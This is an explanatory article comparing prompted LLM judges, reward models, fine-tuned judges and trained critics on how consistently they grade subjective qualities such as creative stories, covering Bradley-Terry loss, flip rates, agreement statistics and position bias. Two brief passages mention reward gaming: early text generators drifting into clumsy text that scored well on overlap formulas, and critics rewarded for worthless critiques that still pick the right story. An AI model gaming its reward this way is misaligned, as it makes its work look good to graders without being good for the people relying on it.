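# Trained critics and reward models compared with prompted LLM judges on subjective qualities

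## What are prompted judges, reward models and trained critics, and what does "consistent" mean?

Automated graders are language models that read a piece of writing and return a score, a preference or a written critique. Developers use them to compare models and to supply the reward signal in training. Software can check a sum or run a program, but there is no answer key for the style of an essay or the emotional effect of a story, so the grader stands in for human readers, who are slow and expensive. Some graders, called LLM (large language model) judges, are general-purpose models that follow instructions in a prompt. Others have been trained on people's choices between texts or on critiques that people wrote. Whether that training makes verdicts more consistent depends partly on what "consistent" means, and it can mean several things.

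Trained graders came before prompted judges. In the mid-2010s some researchers trained text generators by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal to strengthen a model's high-scoring outputs. The rewards were formulas that counted word overlap with a reference text, and the generators drifted into clumsy text that scored well, as *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a model of human choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better one, and a network learned to predict their picks. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text, with people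 choosing between summaries of Reddit posts. Prompted judges date from 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and studied it systematically for the first time, though the paper credits an earlier blog post by the same team and several other papers with trying it. On MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

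### Two stories and five graders

Suppose two writers answer the same prompt, in which a woman finds a stranger's shopping list in a library book. In story A, she buys everything on the list and cooks a meal from it, and the story never explains the list. In story B, which is 50% longer, she recognises her late mother's handwriting. A grader has to choose the better story. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of Reddit stories for this kind of comparison, each pair labelled with a human preference.

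Creativity, style and emotional effect are subjective dimensions, meaning qualities on which competent readers may differ without either being wrong. A reader who admires the restraint of story A and a reader whom story B moved to tears have both read correctly, but a reader who thinks the list came from a cookbook has misread it. Wolfe writes in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* that a judge can check one text by itself against an objective criterion such as factual accuracy, because the text usually either meets the criterion or fails it. According to Wolfe, subjective criteria suit comparison because "which of these is more moving?" has a steadier answer than "how moving is this, out of ten?"

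Five kinds of grader could take on the pair.

| Grader | What goes in | What comes out | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Instructions, the writing prompt, and one or both stories | A choice or a score, often with an explanation | General training, with no training in grading |
| Scalar reward model | The writing prompt and one story at a time | One number per story | Pairs in which a person or an AI model chose the better text |
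| Generative reward model | Usually the writing prompt and both stories | Text that ends in a choice, often after written reasoning | The same kind of pairs |
| Fine-tuned judge | The same as for a prompted judge | A choice or a score in a fixed format, often with a rationale | Graded examples from people or from a stronger model |
| Trained critic | The writing prompt and one or both stories | A critique, usually with a choice | Critiques, at best ones that people wrote |

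A prompted judge is a language model that is given written instructions and the stories to judge, but hasn't been trained specifically to grade. The prompt from Zheng and colleagues, reprinted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), tells the model to be impartial, weigh six factors including creativity, ignore the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and finish with a choice or a tie. The prompt doesn't define creativity, so the judge has to rely on the notion of it that it learned in general training. Chat models have usually been trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zheng and colleagues give as the reason to expect their verdicts to resemble people's.

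Prompts differ in how much work they ask for. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for LLM judges, one prompted judge simply names the preferred response, while another writes its own answer before comparing the two responses. Prompts can also ask for pairwise judging, which compares story A with story B, or pointwise judging, which scores each story alone. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so fifty stories make 1,225 pairs but need only fifty single scores. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

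### The Bradley-Terry loss

A scalar reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. It takes no instructions and writes no text. It might output 1.2 for the writing prompt with story A and 0.4 for the same prompt with story B, so story A ranks higher. The model scores each story separately, so the order of the stories can't affect the result. It also can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, as a pairwise judge can.

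The numbers rest on a formula for choices that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, p, and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). With each strength written as e^r, the chance depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

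In the training data a person has marked one text of each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this quantity small on average:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If story A scores 1.2, story B scores 0.4 and the reader chose A, the gap is 0.8, the probability σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the reader had chosen B, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The larger loss produces a stronger correction, which pushes B's score up and A's down. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

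Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses, since only the gap counts. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it can't be meaningfully compared with a 1.2 from a separately trained model. If the formula fits, a gap of 0.8 predicts that about 69 in 100 readers would choose story A. A small gap can therefore indicate that readers are split, which the verdict "A" alone would hide. The model usually isn't trained on how strongly each reader felt. Annotators sometimes rate the strength of a preference, but the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to keep only its direction.

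### Graders that write their reasons

A generative reward model gives its judgment as text, and it can be made by training a prompted judge. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) starts with a general model as a zero-shot judge, one that works from instructions alone. The model receives the task and two responses and outputs a token for the one it ranks higher, with or without reasoning first. One version of the method then trains the model on reasoning and ranking together. Another collects pairs of rationales, one that led to the correct ranking and one that led to the wrong one, and trains the model to favour the first.

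The training can use the ordinary language-model objective of predicting the next token. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Generative Verifiers* for graders of reasoning problems such as mathematics, where an answer key exists. A grader that writes can also produce several lines of reasoning about the same answer and take a majority vote. Voting would not help a scalar model, because it returns the same number on each pass.

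The weak point in training a model to critique stories is the reward, which the model usually gets when its final choice matches the human label. With only two stories to choose from, a random guess matches the label half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore write a worthless critique, still choose the right story, and be rewarded. Training then reinforces the worthless critique along with the choice.

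A trained critic learns from the reasons as well. If an editor noted that story B introduces the handwriting without preparation and then explains it twice, a critic trained on that note is rewarded for finding those two faults as well as for picking A. Writing such a note takes far more work than clicking on the better story. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, and their method is largely a way of using those critiques to help train on the other pairs.

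Fine-tuned judges are not always trained on human judgments. Wolfe describes PandaLM, which was trained on more than 300,000 examples, each with an instruction, two responses, a verdict and a rationale. GPT-4 generated the verdicts and rationales, so PandaLM learned to imitate a prompted judge. Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Their judge only classified each comparison as a win, loss or tie.

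These terms overlap, and writers use them loosely. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), classes the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model and also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. A generative reward model is a language model with a prompt and some extra training. The confusion also arises because research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics are separate fields. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of their citations are to each other, and that they use different terms for the same methods. For questions about consistency, it is more useful to know whether a grader was trained on graded examples, and who graded them, than what it is called.

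### Four meanings of "consistent"

Papers use "consistency" for different measurements, so a claim that a judge is 90% consistent means little unless we know what varied between the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues report the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the word for verdicts that stay the same when nothing changes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates a judge's "intrinsic consistency" from its alignment with people, and argues that existing evidence seldom shows which of the two has failed.

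The narrowest meaning is repeat consistency, which is whether a judge gives the same answer when asked the identical question again, with the same prompt and the same stories in the same order. A prompted judge may not, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, but even at temperature zero, rounding differences on shared hardware may change a close verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) fixed the model version, set the temperature to zero and still found that verdicts changed in all four judges tested, although the experiments do not isolate the cause. A scalar reward model involves no random choice of words, so story A gets 1.2 every time, apart from rounding differences.

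A judge is robust if its verdict doesn't change when something that shouldn't matter does, such as the order of the two stories, the wording of the instructions or the labels on the texts. A perfectly repeatable judge can still lack robustness. Some experiments don't separate the two properties. Yagubyan asked each judge each question fifty times but shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a changed verdict could reflect chance or order.

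"Consistent" can also mean agreeing with other judges. In Yagubyan's tests, two OpenAI models agreed on the winner in 76% of cases. For a trained grader, it can also mean giving the same verdicts after its developers retrain it on a different sample of the same data. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the human comparisons, and averaged their outputs. They asked people for more comparisons where the predictors disagreed most. They called this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty, and using it to choose comparisons made results worse on some tasks. This matters to anyone who chooses a reward model for its steadiness, because even if one model always gives story A 1.2 and story B 0.4, another trained on the same data by the same method may score B higher.

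The remaining sense of "consistent" is agreement with people, which has a ceiling on subjective qualities. If seven readers in ten prefer story A, a judge that picks A agrees with 70% of them, and no judge can do better on that pair. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore measures how reliable a single human reviewer is and treats that as the limit for agreement between judge and reviewers. Agreement also depends on whose labels are used. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that always choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in one dataset, Nectar, and 27% in another, PPE Best-of-K. Part of the difference comes from how the makers of the two datasets built their pairs, but a judge that favours length would still score high on Nectar and low on PPE Best-of-K.

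Noise between repeats limits the other three. If a judge picks story A in eight runs of ten, a single run can match a fixed human label for that pair at most 80% of the time. Stable repeats don't guarantee the other three, which is why Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call repeat stability necessary but insufficient.

### Measuring agreement

The flip rate measures consistency across repeated runs on one item, as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge picks story A in eight of ten runs and story B in two, the flip rate is 20%. When the judge can also declare a tie, the rate can exceed 50%, as it did on one question in Yagubyan's tests. Ayyagari uses the same name for the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and with the same eight-to-two split, 16 of them disagree, which gives a rate of 36%. Both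 measures are valid, but their results are comparable only after one is converted.

Raw agreement between a judge and a reader can be flattering, because two graders who choose at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance predicts from how often each grader uses each answer. If a judge and a reader agree on 80 of 100 story pairs, and each chooses the first story half the time, chance predicts 50 agreements, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. If they instead label 100 single stories "good" or "bad", and each calls 90 of them good, chance predicts 82 agreements. If they agree on only 80, all of them "good", kappa is slightly below zero. The 76% agreement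 between the two OpenAI judges in Yagubyan's tests corresponds to a kappa of 0.51, which is much less impressive.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more than two graders, and for scores as well as categories. It is one minus the ratio of the average disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if scores were assigned to items at random. Suppose three judges score story A at 6, 7 and 8, and story B at 3, 4 and 5. If disagreement is measured by squared difference, it averages 2 between two scores of the same story and 7 between any two of the six scores, so alpha is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. If all three judges had agreed on each story's score, alpha would be 1.

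The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the stories. The averages for stories A and B are 7 and 4, which have a variance of 4.5. The three judges' own averages are 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, which have a variance of 1, and there is no other variation in this example. The coefficient is therefore 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or 0.82, though two stories are too few for a reliable estimate. Yagubyan applies the measure to a single judge by treating each repeated run as a separate rater.

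All three judges score story A exactly three points above story B and differ only in strictness, so an ordinary correlation between their scores would be perfect. *BenGER* reports several statistics together because a judge that is always two points too harsh can correlate closely with human graders and still fail students the graders would pass. Such an offset does not affect how stories are ranked, but it is a serious problem when a story needs a score of 6 to be published.

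These coefficients depend on the stories as much as on the judges. If story B's scores rise to 5, 6 and 7, the judges differ in strictness exactly as before, but the stories are now closer in quality, and the intraclass correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.33. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) documents the same problem with KR-20, a coefficient psychologists devised for tests made of right-or-wrong items. On one set of responses, KR-20 was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have received the same value, because the set of responses largely determined it. The 0.52 was therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge. Any reliability figure for creative writing needs a description of the writing next to it.

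A more basic weakness of repeat consistency is that a grader can be perfectly consistent while its scores carry no information about the stories. A grader that gives every story a 7 has a flip rate of zero, gives the same scores when the prompt is reworded, and always agrees with a second copy of itself. Only a comparison with human ratings reveals the problem. If readers gave a 7 to 30 out of 100 stories, the grader would match them on 30, which is also the number expected by chance, so kappa would be zero.

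Real judges can come close to giving every text the same score. In Ayyagari's study, the main judge's scores on MT-Bench averaged 9.58 out of 10, and when a judge gives almost everything a 9 or a 10, its repeated scores can't differ much. Norman and colleagues describe the pairwise equivalent, a judge that always picks the first text. Such a judge is perfectly repeatable but completely biased, though swapping the two texts reveals the bias immediately. Their tests found milder cases in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which combined repeat reliability above 0.95 with marked position bias. The Bradley-Terry loss discourages constant scores during training. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 on every pair, the same as a 50/50 guess, and the loss can fall only if the model learns to tell the stories apart.

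## Does a judge give the same verdict twice?

A prompted judge usually gives the same verdict twice, and most exceptions are close calls. Ayyagari measured this with four judges at temperature zero, which should remove all chance from a model's choice of words. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times with the two answers in the same order. The table gives the share of run pairs with different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons.

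| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run stopped early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages mix two very different groups of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A nine-to-one split would give a rate of only 20%, so most of these comparisons were more evenly split than that, and half were seven to three or closer. The other judges differed in how often their verdicts varied, but on the comparisons where they did, two runs disagreed at a similar rate, between 34% and 40% of the time.

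The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not stop the platform from returning stored answers to repeated questions, which would hide some flips. This may partly explain Haiku's near-perfect consistency. Norman and colleagues turned off such caching in their own repeat tests to avoid this problem.

Most of the flips cancelled out in the final rankings. Gemini picked the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the baseline to losing to it under any judge. The noisier judges reshuffled models that were nearly tied. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of run pairs, and even Gemini swapped two neighbouring Llama models in four of its ten AlpacaEval runs.

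This cancelling doesn't help a writer who submits one story or a training process that uses each verdict as a reward. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges on computer-use tasks, found that a second run at temperature 0.7 flipped 6–9% of verdicts while overall accuracy stayed stable, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the changes.

### Runs with sampling switched on

Many people run judges at higher temperatures. Yagubyan ran the two small OpenAI judges at the default temperature of 1 on 29 questions, with 50 trials each, and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. The median question's flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions never flipped, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20%. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were both good, with average scores above 9 out of 10, so the test measures how judges behave on hard choices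 and probably overstates the noise in ordinary use. Shuffling the answers between trials will also have added some flips.

Writing, coding and reasoning questions had the highest flip rates, while knowledge and role-play questions stayed below 5%. With two to four questions in each category, the differences were not statistically significant. The pattern also doesn't establish that judges are less consistent on subjective questions, because role-play is largely subjective and had a low flip rate.

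Comparing Yagubyan's 13.6% with Ayyagari's rates means converting it into disagreement between pairs of runs. If there are two possible verdicts and a share f of runs goes against the majority, two fresh runs disagree with this probability:

P(disagree) = 2f(1 − f)

How often two runs disagree overall depends on how the flips are spread across the questions. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, two runs would disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of the time. At the other extreme, 27.2% of the questions could have a flip rate of 50% while the rest never changed. The average flip rate would still be 13.6%, but two runs would disagree only 13.6% of the time. The figure comparable with Ayyagari's therefore lies between 13.6% and 23.5%, or slightly higher if ties are common.

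Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each model's verdicts were across runs. On MT-Bench, where the judge names a winner or a tie, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B, all below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

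Repeat consistency also depended on the quality being judged. The same models rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave consistent scores across repeats for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alpha on fluency, which covers grammar and sentence style. Fluency is the closest of the four to literary style, so style scores may also be inconsistent. But alpha also drops when scores bunch together, and machine-written summaries may differ little in fluency.

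Clear instructions can make a judge's scores more consistent. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of each score and a model answer, and its five sampled scores per response had an alpha of 0.908. When they removed the score descriptions and told the model to score without reasoning first, alpha fell to 0.818. When they removed the descriptions but kept the reasoning, it was 0.909. Letting a judge reason first may therefore steady its scores when a prompt asks for a "creativity" score without describing what the scores mean.

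### Why temperature zero is not enough

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. At temperature 1, it draws the next token according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still change slightly between runs.

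A judge's verdict on the same input can change because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A cloud server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers.

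Real models keep more digits, so the rounding difference is usually tiny. It matters when two tokens are almost tied for first place, because it can change which one the model writes. The rest of the explanation follows from that token and may lead the model to choose story B instead of story A.

Ayyagari lists two other possible causes. Some large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Customers can't see any of this. Ayyagari presents all three causes as hypotheses.

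Lowering the temperature makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict. In Yagubyan's tests, temperature zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

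### Does training make a judge steadier?

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned judges with general models in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They took responses to 5,000 prompts, had twelve judges score each one ten times at temperature 0.7, and counted how often a score matched the judge's most common score for that response. Scores from Selene 70B, a fine-tuned judge, matched 70–80% of the time, as did scores from Qwen2.5 70B, a general model. The rate was 40–50% for Prometheus-v2, a fine-tuned judge with 7 billion parameters, and about the same for the general model Llama 8B.

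Size therefore predicted repeat consistency better than training did. Selene is not a trained version of Qwen2.5, so their similar consistency doesn't isolate the effect of judge training, but it does show that trained judges aren't always more consistent. A fine-tuned judge still writes its score as a token, and at temperature 0.7 it samples that token at random.

A scalar reward model doesn't sample its output, so only rounding can change its score between runs. It also doesn't write several hundred words of text, in which a small rounding difference could change one word and then the words that follow. If story A scores 1.2 and story B scores 0.4, a rounding difference of 0.0001 can't reverse their order. *VeeReview* (2026), which tested an automated reviewer of software changes, found a similar contrast within one system. The result of a check that followed fixed rules never changed on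 a rerun, while the results of checks that relied on a language model's judgment changed 26–39% of the time.

No published experiment appears to run a scalar and a generative reward model repeatedly on the same texts and compare the results. The argument that the scalar model is more consistent is based on how it produces its score. *AgentOmnia* (2026) defines a measure that would suit such an experiment. A model scores each text several times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measure is 1 minus four times the average variance between the repeats. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed a quarter, so the measure also runs from 0 to 1, and a scalar model should score almost exactly 1. The paper includes the measure because noise in the reward makes each training update less stable.

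### Reading the score from the probabilities

A prompted judge can also produce a score without drawing anything. Just before it writes its score, the model has already assigned a probability to each possible number. Software can read those probabilities and compute their average, which Girrbach and colleagues call a probability-weighted score:

S = Σ s × p(s), summed over every score s on the scale

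Suppose a judge has to score the two stories about the shopping list from 1 to 10, with these probabilities for its next token:

| Score | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |

For story A, S = 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.40 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.6. For story B, S = 6 × 0.30 + 7 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.10 = 6.8. The judge ranks story A higher whenever it assigns these probabilities.

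Other ways of extracting a score from the same judge give different results. At temperature zero, the judge outputs its most likely score, which is 7 for both stories, so they tie. At temperature 1, sampling one score for each story puts A ahead 61% of the time, produces a tie 34% of the time and puts B ahead 5% of the time. The model and its score probabilities are the same in all three cases. *TrustJudge* (2025) also argues that using only the most likely score loses information, because two different sets of probabilities can share a most likely score but have different averages.

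The method also works for other kinds of verdict. When a judge is asked whether a response is good, the probability it gives to "yes" can be the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the written yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of that probability, because 51% and 99% both become "yes". *Reward Auditor* (2025) scores a generative reward model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the token "A" or "B". Such a model could give scores as repeatable as a prompted judge's.

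Girrbach and colleagues also trained linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that computes a number from the model's internal state at the point where the score would appear. A scalar reward model has almost the same design. The main difference is that training a reward model usually also adjusts the language model, which probe training leaves unchanged.

The table shows how often each method ranked the better response higher, averaged over ten sets of response pairs. People or GPT-4 had chosen the better response in each pair.

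| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B (fine-tuned) | 78% | 82% | 74% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | Not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 (fine-tuned) | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first three judges, the repeatable score was also more accurate. Part of the gain arises because written scores often tie, and the researchers broke those ties at random. On single responses, the weighted and written scores correlated about equally well with ratings from people or GPT-4.

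The weighted score failed for Prometheus-v2 because its training had fixed it to one format, and it could not follow a prompt that asked for only a number. Qwen3 14B followed the prompt, but its probabilities were a poor guide to quality. A probe on the same model recovered most of what the weighted score had lost. However, Girrbach and colleagues found that probes varied considerably between training runs.

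Reading a score from the judge's probabilities makes it repeatable only if the text before the score is also the same. A judge that writes its reasoning first may write a different argument on the second run, and the probabilities will change with it. The weighted scores in the table come from judges that gave a number straight away. A generative reward model that reasons before its verdict still has this source of noise, whether its developers read the verdict as a word or as a probability.

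*Auditing the Judge* notes that one commercial service reveals probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens, though that is usually enough for a ten-point scale. The probabilities can also change between identical requests. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT scored the same research abstract five times and gave it a 3 every time. The probability of a 3 ranged from 82% to 92%, with the rest on 4, so the weighted score varied between 3.08 and 3.18. The written score was more repeatable here because rounding to a whole number hid these changes. A difference of 0.1 matters only when two texts have nearly equal scores.

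A judge that always repeats its verdict can also hide how close the choice was. A scalar reward model that gives two stories rewards of 0.50 and 0.45 ranks the first higher on every run, even though a gap that small predicts that only 51% of readers will prefer it. If a sampled judge splits five to five on the same pair, the split at least shows that the choice was difficult.

### Averaging over runs

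When the probabilities are unavailable, or the judge has to reason first, the usual remedy is to run the judge several times and combine the results. For a judge that writes its score directly, the average of many runs approaches the probability-weighted score. In the example above, single scores for story A have a standard deviation of 0.66. Averaging four runs halves this to 0.33, and reducing it to a tenth of the original, 0.066, would take a hundred runs.

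Voting on pairs follows a similar curve. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. On average, three runs were enough to reach 90% agreement, and eleven were enough for 95%. On close calls, where the flip rate was 10% or more, reaching 90% took fifteen runs, and even fifty did not reach 95%.

Judging all 1,225 pairs of fifty stories eleven times takes 13,475 judgments, while a scalar reward model needs fifty passes. Yagubyan suggests running every comparison five to ten times, followed by twenty to fifty runs of those that look uncertain. Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgments, with five runs of fifty stories requiring 250.

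Averaging can also make a judge's scores correlate better with people's. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the mean of five sampled scores from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, against 0.635 for its single score at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.641 and 0.593. The mean beat a majority vote for both models, probably because it can fall between 4 and 5 when the sampled scores are split between them. GPT-4o did almost as well, at 0.664, when it gave five scores without writing any reasoning, which makes each run much cheaper.

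Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting improved judgments of whether summaries were factually accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69.8% to 72.3%. They also report that switching sampling off hurts accuracy, but the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. In both studies, the benefit seems to come from combining several answers, and there is little sign that a single sampled answer is better than one produced with sampling off.

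### Stable scores that disagree with people

Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's only 0.340. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low correlations, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

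The responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and many of the questions had right answers, so the human raters had an easier task than readers of short stories would. But a model can also give consistent answers more often than it agrees with people when the judgments are more personal. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read people's written comments about an experience and predicted the rating they had given it. Across 11,020 cases, it made the same prediction in all three runs 80.9% of the time and agreed with the people's own ratings 67% of the time.

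Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem with twelve judges of student essays. One or two runs at temperature 0.7 were enough for dependable scores, meaning that more runs by the same judge would change them little. On Brazilian exam essays, however, the judges' average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Sunkavalli writes that replication "sharpens a biased number", since more runs would have brought each judge closer to its own average without narrowing the gap between judges.

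## Do verdicts survive a change of order, wording or training run?

Asking a judge the identical question again is an easy test of consistency. In ordinary use, a developer may also swap the order of the two stories, reword the instructions or retrain the grader on newer labels, while the stories stay the same. How a grader works determines which of these changes can affect its verdicts.

### The order of the texts

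The order in which a judge reads two stories in one prompt can affect which one it chooses, whether or not it was trained as a grader. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a position flip when swapping the texts changes which one the judge prefers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, counted flips on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs in which many of the wrong answers look more polished than the right ones. Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, flipped on 32.0% of pairs, while releases of the stronger MiniMax M2 flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across eight judges, more accurate judges tended to flip less often (a correlation of −0.957), but all eight flipped on some pairs.

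Norman and colleagues ran every pair in both orders with 21 judges and measured how far the win share of the text shown first differed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. This measure misses flips that cancel out. If a judge favours whichever text comes first on ten pairs and whichever comes second on ten others, the gap is zero even though all twenty verdicts depended on the order.

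The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave three judges pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 908 pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Haiku, the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's tests, chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, on 273 of its 329 pairs. But in Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most trials on 21 of 29 chat questions. A correction for position bias developed on one kind of text may therefore worsen the bias on another.

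*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are similar in quality, as two competent stories often will be. The survey also describes a remedy that works only for trained judges, which is to reward the judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being right. *DIAL* (2026) divides existing remedies into those that correct individual verdicts afterwards and those that change the judge through training.

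The standard correction is to run each pair in both orders, which turns the 1,225 comparisons among fifty stories into 2,450. *Will the Judge Flip?* suggests a way to reduce that work. The researchers trained linear probes on the internal states of four judges during a single run, and the probes were better than a baseline without access to those states at predicting which verdicts a swap would overturn.

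A scalar reward model needs none of this, because it scores each story separately.

### Ties and cycles

When the two orders give different winners, evaluators often record a tie, but the resulting verdicts can contradict each other. *TrustJudge* tested judges this way on sets of four responses and looked for two kinds of contradiction. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and A fails to beat C. In a tie contradiction, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. At least one of these appeared in 7.2% of sets for Llama 3.1 70B, 11.7% for GPT-4o and 32.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Sets of five responses give more chances for a contradiction, and GPT-4o's figure rose to 24.3%.

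Most of the contradictions involved ties, and these are less serious than they sound. Suppose a careful reader would give three stories 7.0, 6.6 and 6.2 but can't notice a difference smaller than half a point. The reader will reasonably call the first two equal and the last two equal, yet prefer the first to the third. A true cycle, in which a single judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is harder to excuse.

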